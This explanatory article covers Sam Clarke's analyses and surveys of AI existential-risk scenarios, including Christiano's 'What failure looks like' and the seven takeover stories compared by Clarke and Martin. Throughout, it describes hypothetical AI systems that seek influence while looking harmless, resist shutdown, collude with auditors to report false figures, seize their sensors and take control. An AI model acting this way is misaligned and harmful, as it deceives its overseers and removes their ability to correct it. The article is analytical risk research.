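# Sam Clarke's classifications of AI risk scenarios and how they were used

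## Sam Clarke's work and the first scenario Clarke analysed

Sam Clarke is a researcher in AI governance, the study of the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Between 2020 and 2023 he wrote a series of posts, a survey and a paper on how AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Other writers had already proposed risk scenarios, or threat models, which are step-by-step stories of how AI leads to such a catastrophe. Clarke and his co-authors mostly worked from these scenarios, spelling out what each one assumes and sorting them.

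Clarke has a background in computer science and philosophy. He did most of the work on his first analysis during a 2020 summer research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He then studied the main sources of risk from advanced AI at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. His next post was Strategy Manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, according to *Sam Clarke*, a staff profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In *Aptitudes for AI governance work* (2023), he wrote that he had about three years of full-time experience in the field. He is not on the May 2024 staff list in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* or on GovAI's 2026 *Team* page.

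His main works are:

- September 2020: Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, an analysis of one scenario.
- June 2021: *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, on which scenarios researchers thought likely.
- September 2021: *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, with Sammy Martin, a comparison of seven scenarios, and its sequel *Investigating AI takeover scenarios*.
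- January 2022: *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* and *The longtermist AI governance landscape*. "Longtermist" governance work takes its motive from AI's effects on the very long-term future.
- June 2022: *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, with Jess Whittlestone, on lasting changes to science, cooperation, power, values and the way societies form beliefs.
- August 2022: *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).
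- March 2023: *Deference on AI timelines*, the results of a second survey.
- June 2023: *Some talent needs in AI governance* and *Aptitudes for AI governance work*.

Nothing newer had joined Clarke's list of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where most of this work appeared, by mid-2026.

### The scenarios before Clarke

The best-known scenario in 2020 came from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this scenario, a single AI system improves very quickly, surpasses human abilities and gains a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. Its goals differ from those its makers intended, and it takes control of the future because more resources and less interference help with almost any goal. Researchers call this outcome unipolar because one system ends up in control, as opposed to a multipolar outcome, in which many do.

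By 2020 this story had drawn a good deal of criticism. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, questioned its philosophical assumptions. They distinguished intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader problem-solving ability that also draws on tools. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced how the case for worrying about AI had changed since Bostrom's book. Bostrom had relied on a sudden jump in one system's capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two researchers who write on AI risk, dropped this assumption but still worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Others focused instead on misuse or war between great powers.

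Most of the newer scenarios existed only as blog posts, without the detail of a book or the rigour of peer review. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett said this weakness motivated their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

The most influential of these posts was Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which tells a story in two parts. In Part 1, machine learning is much better at tasks where it can try many options and measure which ones work, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, than at tasks without such a measure, such as helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her. People therefore give AI systems proxies, such as reported crime instead of actual crime, or profit instead of value to customers. This works for a while and people get richer, but eventually improving the proxies no longer gives people what they wanted. A police system, for example, improves its numbers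 by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Repairing the proxies becomes too complicated for humans, who hand that job to machines as well. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going, possibly without any moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Part 1 mainly describes outer misalignment, in which the objective used to train a system rewards behaviour that people do not want.

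Part 2 concerns inner misalignment, in which a system ends up with a goal different from its training objective. Training searches through a vast number of policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence will also score well, because good behaviour is the best way to gain influence while humans are still in charge. Such systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Some small failures may expose them, but society eventually depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. At that point the systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures, and afterwards humans cannot remove the systems that remain. Christiano calls this ending a "bang" and the ending of part 1 a "whimper". Both fit the definition of AI takeover that Clarke and Martin later adopted, in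 which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future.

### Why people might be unable to correct course

Clarke chose part 1 because he found it more confusing than part 2. He called the result his best guess after about 70 hours of work and conversations with about ten people. AI systems do not kill everyone in part 1, so it is an existential catastrophe only if the bad situation is permanent. Clarke calls this lock-in, meaning that humanity gets stuck in a state of the world it can no longer correct. But people correct bad policies fairly often, and Christiano had not said much about why they would fail to do so here. Clarke proposed five mechanisms. The first three explain why people would delay fixing the problem even though some of them could see it, and the last two explain how that delay makes the situation permanent.

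The first is short-term incentives combined with a collective action problem. A company or government that refuses on principle to use AI falls behind its rivals and loses influence, so each one deploys it even if all would be better off holding back. Clarke's example is predictive policing in the United States. Police departments have crime targets and tight budgets, and a biased algorithm is cheaper than staff who would think hard about fairness. A chief who stopped using it would risk their career if reported crime rose. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for his Alignment Newsletter, doubted that the example fits. He wrote that people who could take the long view would not obviously choose more crime, higher costs and purely human bias over less crime and a biased algorithm. Clarke granted the point but added that one would also have to consider the chance that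 using the algorithm now entrenches it or sets a precedent for worse systems later.

The second is regulatory capture. People who profit from the systems will lobby against limits on them. Clarke cites the $17 million Facebook spent lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to bring in new rules.

The third mechanism, genuine ambiguity, does not require bad faith. In part 1, most people are better off for some time, and there are reasonable arguments that the machines' goals are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Optimists also have better evidence, because the systems are improving exactly what people measure, while a critic may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Clarke compares this to the long argument over whether capitalism is good or bad in the long run. The more people disagree about whether there is a problem, the harder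 it is for them to act on it together.

Clarke illustrates the fourth mechanism, dependency and deskilling, with a thought experiment in which research shows that using electricity will eventually make the future worse than it could have been. People would try to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but they would be very unlikely to give up electricity, because doing so would destabilise society and might cause other disasters. AI could become just as hard to give up. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, there would be little reason to pay for medical and law schools, so people would also lose the skills needed to replace the AI systems.

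The fifth mechanism is opposition to taking back influence. Christiano had written that "millions of optimizers" would come to resist large-scale repairs, and Clarke distinguishes two ways this could happen. First, systems might shape what people see and want, so that fewer people notice a problem. Clarke's present-day example is Stuart Russell's claim that recommender algorithms push users towards extreme views because extreme users click more predictably. Second, systems might resist being switched off, since a shutdown lowers the scores they are trying to raise.

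How far this resistance goes depends on the kind of AI in use. Clarke thought the prospects were better in a world of many AI services, each with a narrow, bounded task. A police system that minimises the complaints it receives by the end of the day will not run a ten-year propaganda campaign, though it might offer better protection to people who do not complain. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that such a world is unlikely to last, because anyone who wants money, political power or military advantage gains a lot from systems that plan far ahead on open-ended problems, so people will build them even if this eventually ruins everyone. Clarke's reading of Christiano also shifted in her direction. He later wrote that he and others had mistaken part 1 for a story about narrow systems or systems without goals, and that Christiano had meant the same kind of capable, goal-directed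 AI in both parts. This makes the more hopeful case in the 2020 analysis less relevant to the scenario it was meant to explain.

### Three historical precedents

To argue that the mechanisms are plausible as well as possible, Clarke looked for cases in which they had already operated.

| Mechanism | Climate change | Agricultural revolution | Colonisation of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and collective action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
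| Regulatory capture | Yes | No | No |
| Genuine ambiguity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dependency and deskilling | No | Yes | No |
| Opposition to taking back influence | No | No | Yes |

In the case of climate change, electricity companies that burn fossil fuels outcompete those that do not. Five oil companies have spent €251 million since 2010 lobbying to weaken EU climate law. Scientists did not reach a consensus on human responsibility for climate change until the 1990s. The damage is irreversible for physical reasons, but Clarke notes that this differs from the kind of permanence he is trying to explain.

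The agricultural revolution comes closer. Farming may have made the average life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, physical strain and a poorer diet, although Clarke acknowledges some controversy over the skeletal evidence about diet. But farmers outnumbered foragers and displaced them, so each community had to adopt farming or risk destruction. After a few generations of farming, a community had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering, and had probably lost the skills to do so.

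New Zealand is the case Clarke considers a fairly close analogy. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools for land, and tribes that refused were in danger, because those without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. For the Māori as a whole, the trade was a disaster. In 1848 over 30% of the country was sold for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Yet early contact was mostly peaceful and brought economic gains, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. By 1872 they had substantial influence over the country's future. Shah particularly praised this analogy as close to how he would expect the AI version to go.

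No precedent shows all five mechanisms. Dependency and opposition, the two that are supposed to make lock-in permanent, appear once each and never together. Shah thought these two mattered most and considered the other three relevant but less important, so the precedents give the least support to the mechanisms most important to the argument. Clarke also chose cases in which things had gone wrong, and he suggested that future work look for cases in which people recovered despite the same pressures. He called the evidence from precedent far from decisive, and said he could imagine changing his mind completely if he learned more about the speed of AI progress or the generality of the systems.

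He did think AI could be worse than the precedents in some respects. Misinformation could do harm without convincing anyone of a falsehood, by distracting the people trying to understand the problem. Part 1 also describes an economy that no longer needs most humans, whereas farms and factories always needed workers.

The effect of speed is less clear-cut. Faster change leaves less time to fix a problem but makes it harder to ignore, and people might have done more about climate change if it had arrived sooner. Much depends on warning shots, which are small or medium accidents that reveal a danger before it becomes irreversible. If progress is too fast, the first accident may itself be irreversible, and if it is too slow, people may ignore the accidents or never see one. On balance, Clarke leaned towards thinking that faster change is worse, because institutions respond slowly even to alarming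 problems. He therefore wanted institutions that could respond to a warning shot, and a reputable literature describing in advance what one would look like.

### How bad the locked-in world would be

Clarke left this question open. He listed possibilities ranging from slow extinction, as happens to insects today without anyone intending it, through comfortable lives in addictive virtual worlds, to a future much better than the present that still wastes most of humanity's potential. He thought Christiano had in mind a world somewhat better than today's, in which human values are one force among many, but he did not see why that was the most likely result.

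Existing institutions that chase proxies give mixed evidence. CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and judge officers, at first made cities much safer but later encouraged police to underreport crime. In one year New York's official figures showed crime falling by 80%, while officers interviewed put the fall at about 40%. Clarke, who took these claims from a podcast, thought CompStat might have left cities less safe overall. The pressure on academics to publish also does some harm, but plenty of good research still gets done.

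Clarke suggested that AI might do worse than either, partly because it is harder to see inside a machine learning system than inside a human institution, where people who tamper with the numbers tend to get caught. Shah disagreed, arguing that machine learning systems are far easier to interpret than human brains, so replacing people with them one by one should not make an institution more opaque. A commenter named Ofer answered that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Clarke conceded part of Shah's point. He had been imagining AI systems that replace whole institutions, and he agreed that part 1 is closer to the replacement of individuals. But he doubted that an organisation made of AI systems would keep its human structure, because people start at the bottom and earn trust as they learn, whereas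 an AI "CEO" could copy itself into the intern's job. He added that competition might favour designs that nobody can follow. Shah agreed with most of this, and described his own case for continued interpretability as not particularly strong.

Donald Hobson, another commenter, thought Clarke's range of outcomes was far too wide. He argued that if AI systems push almost any easily measured goal hard enough, the best-scoring world looks nothing like the present one. He saw no sharp line between a law-enforcement AI that funds education and one that rewires human brains to make them perfectly obedient. In his view, once AI systems are far more capable than people, the atoms in human bodies are worth more to them than anything people can offer in trade, and humans survive only if some system is specifically trying to keep them alive. Hobson allowed that decades might pass first, with things going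 wrong in the way Christiano described. On this view, the five mechanisms explain why people waste those decades, and extinction follows. His argument needs systems that keep optimising without limit, unlike the police system whose objective covers complaints only until the end of the day. Like Kosoy's objection, it depends on whether people would be content to build only systems with such limits.

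## The 2020 survey of which AI catastrophes researchers thought likely

In August 2020, Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance to measure how much they disagreed about the full range of risk scenarios. Of these, 75 (56%) replied. The invited researchers worked independently or at one of at least a dozen organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nearly all of them studied these risks for a living, so their answers do not represent AI researchers in general.

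Respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate how likely each scenario was to be the one that had happened. An answer of 20% for war therefore does not mean a 20% chance of such a war. For someone who puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 1%, it means a 0.2% chance, and for someone who puts the overall risk at 50%, it means 10%. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives the five descriptions that respondents saw, which in substance were:

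- **"Superintelligence":** A single AI system with hostile goals quickly takes over, and the future contains very little of what people value.
- **Part 2 of "What failure looks like":** Influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Part 1 of "What failure looks like":** AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future. Cases in which either of the previous scenarios also occurs do not count.
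- **War:** Developments in AI exacerbate a war between humans, which leads to a catastrophe that would not have happened without them. The immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.
- **Misuse:** One or more actors intentionally misuse AI and cause a catastrophe, other than in a war that would not have occurred without AI.

The survey included these five because earlier discussions had featured them most. A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else. Respondents picked probabilities from a list, since people reason poorly about very small numbers. They skipped any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

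### How far the researchers disagreed

The median estimates for the five scenarios were similar, all between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual answers varied much more. For "Superintelligence", the lower quartile was 5% and the upper quartile 20%, a gap of 15 percentage points, and for other options the gap was as wide as 31 points. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. High answers like these pulled the means above the medians, to between 15% and 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other".

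The authors also reported that 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. The first figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because six options that share 100% average less than 17% each, and almost anyone with an opinion will put one of them at 10% or below. It does show that few respondents were so unsure that they spread their probability evenly.

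A better measure is the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between a respondent's answer and the mean answer. If everyone agreed, it would be zero. For the opposite extreme, the authors imagined six equal camps, each certain of a different option. One sixth of respondents would then give a particular scenario 100% and the other five sixths would give it 0%, for a mean of one sixth, or about 17%. The believers would be 5/6 away from that mean and everyone else 1/6 away, so the average distance would be

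(1/6 × 5/6) + (5/6 × 1/6) = 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 ≈ 28 percentage points.

The actual figures were between 9 and 18 points, or roughly a third to two thirds of the way to complete polarisation. This is a lot of disagreement when the means are only 15% to 25%, but it does not look like a field split into rival camps. Respondents were also not very confident in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

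Respondents agreed somewhat more about broad types of risk. The first three scenarios all involve powerful AI systems with the wrong goals taking control of the future, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. This is more than the sum of the three separate medians, because medians do not add up the way means do. If three people each give 40% to a different one of these scenarios and 5% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 5%, but each person's total is 50%. Researchers can therefore share a worry about misaligned AI while disagreeing about the form it will take. The other half of the median respondent's probability went to war, misuse and "other".

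Most respondents (69%) had also lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence", the best-known scenario, since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that this did not necessarily mean respondents doubted the scenario's premises, because they may have come to think that something else would happen first. The three authors also regretted the label, since Bostrom's book of the same name describes many other scenarios.

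Their main conclusion was that researchers should examine more of these scenarios in detail. "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the others, yet respondents did not consider it clearly more likely. They acknowledged that the disagreement could also be a reason to stop, since further attempts to clarify the issues may not help if people still differ after several. But they thought too few people had tried for this to be a good reason.

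### Inconsistent means and an unpublished paper

When Clarke and Martin compared takeover scenarios three months after the survey results came out, they gave a more detailed breakdown of the means: 16% for "Superintelligence", 16% for part 2, 18% for part 1, 26% for war and misuse together, and 25% for "other". The 26% is inconsistent with the original post, which states that war and misuse each had a mean of at least 15%, so together they should come to about 30% or more.

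Neither post explains the difference. Clarke and Martin mentioned that they had added up each respondent's answers before averaging, but this changed the total for the three takeover scenarios only from 50% to 49%. In a comment under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke pointed out the rule about skipping unfamiliar scenarios. Because of this rule, the means for different scenarios can come from different groups of people and need not add up to 100%. But he brought it up to explain why the correlations between scenarios were weak, not to account for the 26%.

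The full results might settle the matter, but the authors published only an abbreviated version and offered the rest on request. Clarke and Martin cited a preprint of the complete paper, *Existential Risks from AI: A Survey of Expert Opinion*, which was not public when Scott Alexander wrote about it in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* in August 2021. It does not seem to have been released since.

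### Faults in the questions

Several respondents complained that the scenarios overlapped. The descriptions distinguish part 1 from the other two takeover scenarios, and misuse from war, but they don't rule out other overlaps. A war in which influence-seeking AI systems seize control could count as both war and part 2. The authors had noticed the problem before they launched the survey. They tested the questions on about ten calls, in which a tester filled in the survey while thinking aloud, and the testers repeatedly contradicted one another about whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive. In 2023 Clarke cited the overlap as one reason not to derive research priorities from the survey's figures.

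Two readers questioned the survey's definition of the catastrophe, which covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, if anyone had built one by then. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have told respondents so. The other objected that too much AI and too little AI call for opposite remedies. The authors answered that they had asked what would go wrong, not what anyone should do about it.

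That is a fair defence, but the definition still makes the results harder to interpret. None of the five scenarios involves too little AI, so anyone who took the definition literally had to put those cases under "other", the option with the highest median. Even without those cases, "other" covered both new and familiar worries. According to the authors, most of the scenarios that respondents described there had no public write-up, which suggests that researchers had worries nobody had yet examined. But Clarke and Martin later found that at least a few were explicitly variations on "Superintelligence" or "What failure looks like", so not all of the 20% reflects unexplored dangers.

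In October 2021, Clarke wrote up what he had learned from running the survey. He thought the field did not yet have concepts precise enough for the questions he had asked. "Existential catastrophe", for example, is much vaguer than "at least a 10% reduction in the value of the future". When a concept is vague, two people may answer different questions without anyone noticing, and the average of their answers means little. He did not think sharper wording would have solved this, because for many of these concepts nobody had yet found a way of dividing up the possibilities that nearly all respondents would accept. He had already seen this problem in another part of the survey, about why people work on AI risk. Some respondents rejected or misunderstood its distinction between "general" and "specific" arguments, so Clarke and his co-authors could draw no clear conclusions.

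This affects the main finding more than overlap does. Two researchers who gave part 1 probabilities of 5% and 40% may have disagreed about the future or had different events in mind, and the published figures don't show which.

Clarke also regretted that the authors had not preregistered the survey by committing to hypotheses and methods of analysis before seeing the data. They had hoped that something interesting would emerge from the results, and reviewers found flaws in their first conclusions. The lack of preregistration matters more for the authors' choice of which patterns to emphasise than for the medians and quartiles, which only describe what people answered.

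His remedy was to ask more free-form questions, such as what respondents would expect to have caused a catastrophe, or to replace the survey with interviews. Several readers had found the answers to the survey's two free-form questions the most interesting part. A survey specialist at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, agreed that such questions have advantages but warned against adding too many. Respondents may still have different concepts in mind, which makes their answers hard to compare, and researchers must use their own judgment to sort them. Fixing the categories in advance limits this problem but again forces answers into preset options. Open questions also tire or annoy some respondents, who then skip questions or drop out, and those who remain may differ from those who leave. The specialist suggested separate studies, such as interviews followed by a survey. This seems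 the better plan for a field without agreed concepts, since the interviews would show which distinctions respondents accept before anyone attaches numbers to them.

### Later surveys

As of May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) listed only two surveys of safety and governance specialists, the 2020 survey and one on the overall probability of a bad outcome. In October and November 2022, 107 of 229 invited people answered Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. It covered plans, funding goals and total risk, but not how respondents would divide that risk among scenarios.

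Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, still found a lack of data on which arguments and scenarios experts consider most plausible. The 2020 survey had put that question to specialists in AI risk. Field instead surveyed 111 people from machine learning more broadly, two thirds of them academics, and did not ask for probabilities of scenarios. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short text. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Respondents to the 2020 survey were meant to skip scenarios they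 had not thought about for an hour, so many of Field's respondents might have had to leave most of that form blank. About 10% of those Field invited replied, and Field acknowledged that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

A group at University College London tried the free-form approach on a large scale. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports 3,718 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of them and alignment and control for 4.0%, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 9.9% for misuse. These shares are consistent with the 2020 results, because people can consider a catastrophe possible and still worry more about something else. The group sorted the answers by hand, and the results support the specialist's warning. It defined "misuse" as incorrect or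 inappropriate use, but its example answer calls AI "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", which would fit malicious use just as well.

Clarke had also suggested the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons, see those of their peers and then revise their own over several rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 types of risk in three rounds in late 2025. The researchers asked about harms above a stated threshold by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion, rather than about an existential catastrophe. Assuming that organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts put the chance of such harm at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% from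 the centralisation of power.

The threshold is much more precise than anything in the 2020 survey but also far lower, since a million deaths would not come close to ending humanity's potential. The earlier problems also recurred in new forms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and that experts may have imagined different routes to the same threshold. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the 24 risks, no more than 26.8% of them chose any one risk.

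Other surveys cover one danger at a time. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports a survey of US officials, former officials and other experts, conducted between April and July 2026. Over half thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was at or above the level they considered acceptable, and 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development. Such answers cannot be used to rank scenarios, because respondents were not asked to compare them.

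The later survey with the most similar respondents is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026. It covers 59 people who attended that year's Summit on Existential Security and agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%, but they did not divide this risk among scenarios. They also rated whether various problems should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (fewer) to +2 (more). Takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this second problem, while those who expected this later leaned towards fewer.

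These respondents may still consider misaligned AI at least as great a danger, because a problem can be very likely and need no extra money if many people already work on it. One commenter suspected that respondents had also understood the question differently, with some asking for more of everything and others assuming a fixed budget. The commenter also thought the guest list represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and noted that the organisers' reading list had promoted the case for working on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the list. Respondents also differed over what "disempowerment" meant. One did not count futures in which human preferences remain a major influence, and another thought that humans could permanently lose power without the future being bad.

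## How Clarke and Martin told takeover scenarios apart, and Clarke's wider classifications

By 2021 researchers had published several detailed stories of AI takeover, and Clarke and Sammy Martin, another AI governance researcher, found it hard to see how they differed. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin compared seven of them using three variables:

- **Speed:** whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest.
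- **Number of systems:** whether one AI system takes over (unipolar) or many do (multipolar).
- **Alignment:** which undesirable goals the systems pursue, and whether these come from outer or inner misalignment.

In all seven scenarios, including part 1 of "What failure looks like", the AI systems are capable across many domains and can carry out long-term plans in the physical world.

Two of the scenarios are fast. "Brain in a box" is the single-system takeover from *Superintelligence*. The system pursues its training objective, such as maximising production, in the outer-misaligned version and some arbitrary goal in the inner-misaligned version. Clarke and Martin doubted that the difference would matter much in practice, since either system would seize control. But people might bargain with a system early on if they understood its goal well enough to threaten it.

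The other fast scenario, "Flash economy", comes from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. Several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid fighting each other. Each system runs much of an industry. In the first year, much of humanity gets free housing and luxuries. By the second year, people depend on the machine economy and can no longer oppose it. Eventually it uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need.

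The five slow scenarios include both parts of "What failure looks like". Christiano also wrote "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (AAFS), in which people train AI systems to make the world look good to human judges. People patch problems as they appear, such as a factory's AI colluding with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue, until the systems are powerful enough to seize the sensors and kill or disempower anyone who might interfere. In Critch's "Production Web", the systems maximise output regardless of human approval. In "Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage", by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, one of many systems buys more computing hardware, improves itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat everyone else.

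| Scenario | Speed | Systems in control | Misalignment | When humans lose control for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner | After the system's rapid self-improvement |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer | Once the machine economy can defend itself |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer | Gradually, at no definite point |
| AAFS | Slow | Many | Outer, more severe | When the systems can seize their sensors |
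| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer, more severe still | When humans can no longer stop production |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner | During a war, disaster or other crisis |
| Soft takeoff | Slow | One | Outer or inner | When one system can defeat all its rivals |

### Whether three variables are enough

Clarke and Martin said that these three variables were sufficient to distinguish the scenarios. This is false if each variable has only two values, because Part 1, AAFS and Production Web are all slow, multipolar and outer-misaligned. No scenario is fast, multipolar and inner-misaligned, although it is easy to imagine a flash economy whose systems have picked up arbitrary goals in training. The gap probably reflects which stories people had written by 2021.

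The claim holds only because Clarke and Martin treat outer misalignment as a matter of degree. They compare a training objective to a "sensory window" through which an AI system views the world. The window consists of human feedback and measures such as GDP, unemployment and approval ratings, and training favours systems that make the view look good. The wider and more detailed the window, the harder it is for a system to do serious harm without spoiling the view.

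Part 1 has the widest window. The world continues to look fairly good as humans lose influence, and Clarke and Martin put the chance that AI systems leave some people alone at perhaps 50%. In AAFS, what the window shows is easier to fake, so AI systems are much less likely to leave anyone alone. In Production Web, the window shows little besides output, and Clarke and Martin considered extinction the only likely result.

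A narrower window also makes the point of no return come earlier, because systems need less skill to take control without people's measurements showing it. It makes warning shots more likely or more severe, since training punishes fewer kinds of accident. The claim about warning shots assumes that people deploy systems that are not yet capable enough to realise that causing accidents will get them shut down. Clarke and Martin thought this plausible, because developers have an incentive to deploy a system as soon as it is profitable.

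The idea of degrees works well for these three scenarios but less well for part 2, which Clarke and Martin described as worse still. Part 2 involves inner misalignment, and they acknowledged that it could happen whether or not the training objective was good. Its systems may end up with worse goals than those in Production Web, but not because anyone gave them a narrower window.

### What each scenario has to assume

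Martin wrote the sequel, *Investigating AI takeover scenarios*, with Clarke's help. He compared the same stories on four further characteristics, which Martin and Clarke (2021), in *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?*, a short introduction to both posts, define roughly as follows:

- **Crucial decisions:** the specific human choices that a takeover requires.
- **Competitive pressures:** how strong the incentives are to deploy AI systems despite the danger.
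- **Takeover capabilities:** how powerful the systems that take over are.
- **Hackability of alignment:** how easily people can correct misbehaviour with incremental fixes.

His main conclusion was that slow scenarios need stronger competitive pressures, while fast scenarios need more capable AI. In a fast scenario, nobody has time to respond. A slow scenario lasts for years, often with visible accidents, so there must be a reason people keep deploying the systems anyway. The AI in a slow scenario can be less capable because people hand it factories, money and infrastructure. A brain in a box has to defeat the whole world starting from almost nothing, probably through persuasion and hacking, whereas in part 1 no system needs to seize power at all.

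This comparison shows what someone would have to believe to find each story plausible, but not which beliefs are correct. Martin set out two opposing analogies for competitive pressures. If AI is like nuclear weapons, people will hold back once they see how dangerous it is. This analogy requires that a smaller disaster happens first, that the harm quickly follows the mistake, and that people are sure in advance that deployment would be catastrophic. If AI is more like fossil fuels, the profits come early while the damage comes late and falls mostly on other people, so deployment continues.

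The capabilities needed for takeover were similarly uncertain. An analogy with economics suggests that a system would first need a substantial share of the world's resources, while one with history suggests that it might not have to be much more intelligent than a clever human.

Martin argued that a scenario is less plausible if it requires many separate decisions to go wrong, but he did not try to predict which decisions people would make. Brain in a box requires few such decisions, since someone only has to build the system and then either release it or fail to contain it. Flash economy also requires the key breakthrough to leak or spread quickly, because otherwise one group would monopolise it.

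Hackability is the most interesting of the four characteristics because the danger is greatest in the middle of the range. If fixes always work, people can correct AI systems as they go. If fixes never work, a series of early accidents may persuade people to stop. But if fixes work on weaker systems and fail on stronger ones, each repair makes people confident enough to hand over more power. Martin thought outer alignment was heading for this middle case, because the best workable method at the time was to train systems to make the world look good to human judges. The argument that unfixable systems would be safer is less secure, since it relies on people responding sensibly to the accidents, and the same post gives reasons to think they might not.

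The two posts differ on how strong competitive pressures are in AAFS. The first says they probably need to be somewhat higher than in part 1, or AI progress somewhat faster, because AAFS has more warning shots and something stronger must be keeping people from stopping. The sequel says the pressures are weaker than in part 1, because people in AAFS coordinate on many attempts to fix the systems. Martin cited Christiano's remark that society handles AI more competently in the story than he expects.

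Both arguments make sense because one concerns the pressure to keep using AI and the other concerns the pressure to skimp on making it safe. Martin defines the term by the first pressure but later uses it to explain how much effort people put into alignment and oversight. A society can be unwilling to give up AI and still spend heavily on repairing it, as happens in AAFS. Splitting the variable in two would remove the contradiction.

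Martin also varied the four characteristics to produce new scenarios:

- **Takeover by narrow AI:** a system only slightly ahead of its rivals has one trick, such as manipulation or a specific deadly technology, that exploits a weakness in human society.
- **Compounding disasters:** AI advisers mislead governments and autonomous weapons attack cities. The damage leaves society too weak to resist a later takeover by fairly modest systems.
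- **Automated war:** military AI systems serve their operators' goals well but misjudge each other and their own chances of winning, and fight destructive wars to which they have committed in advance.
- **Failed Production Web:** the systems running the economy defraud each other and end up in a physical war that kills humans as a side effect.

None of these four fills the empty combination in the first post, because they all develop slowly. But they show that the original variables are incomplete. In Automated war, the main flaw is in how the systems interact, and knowing whether each system is outer- or inner-misaligned would not reveal it.

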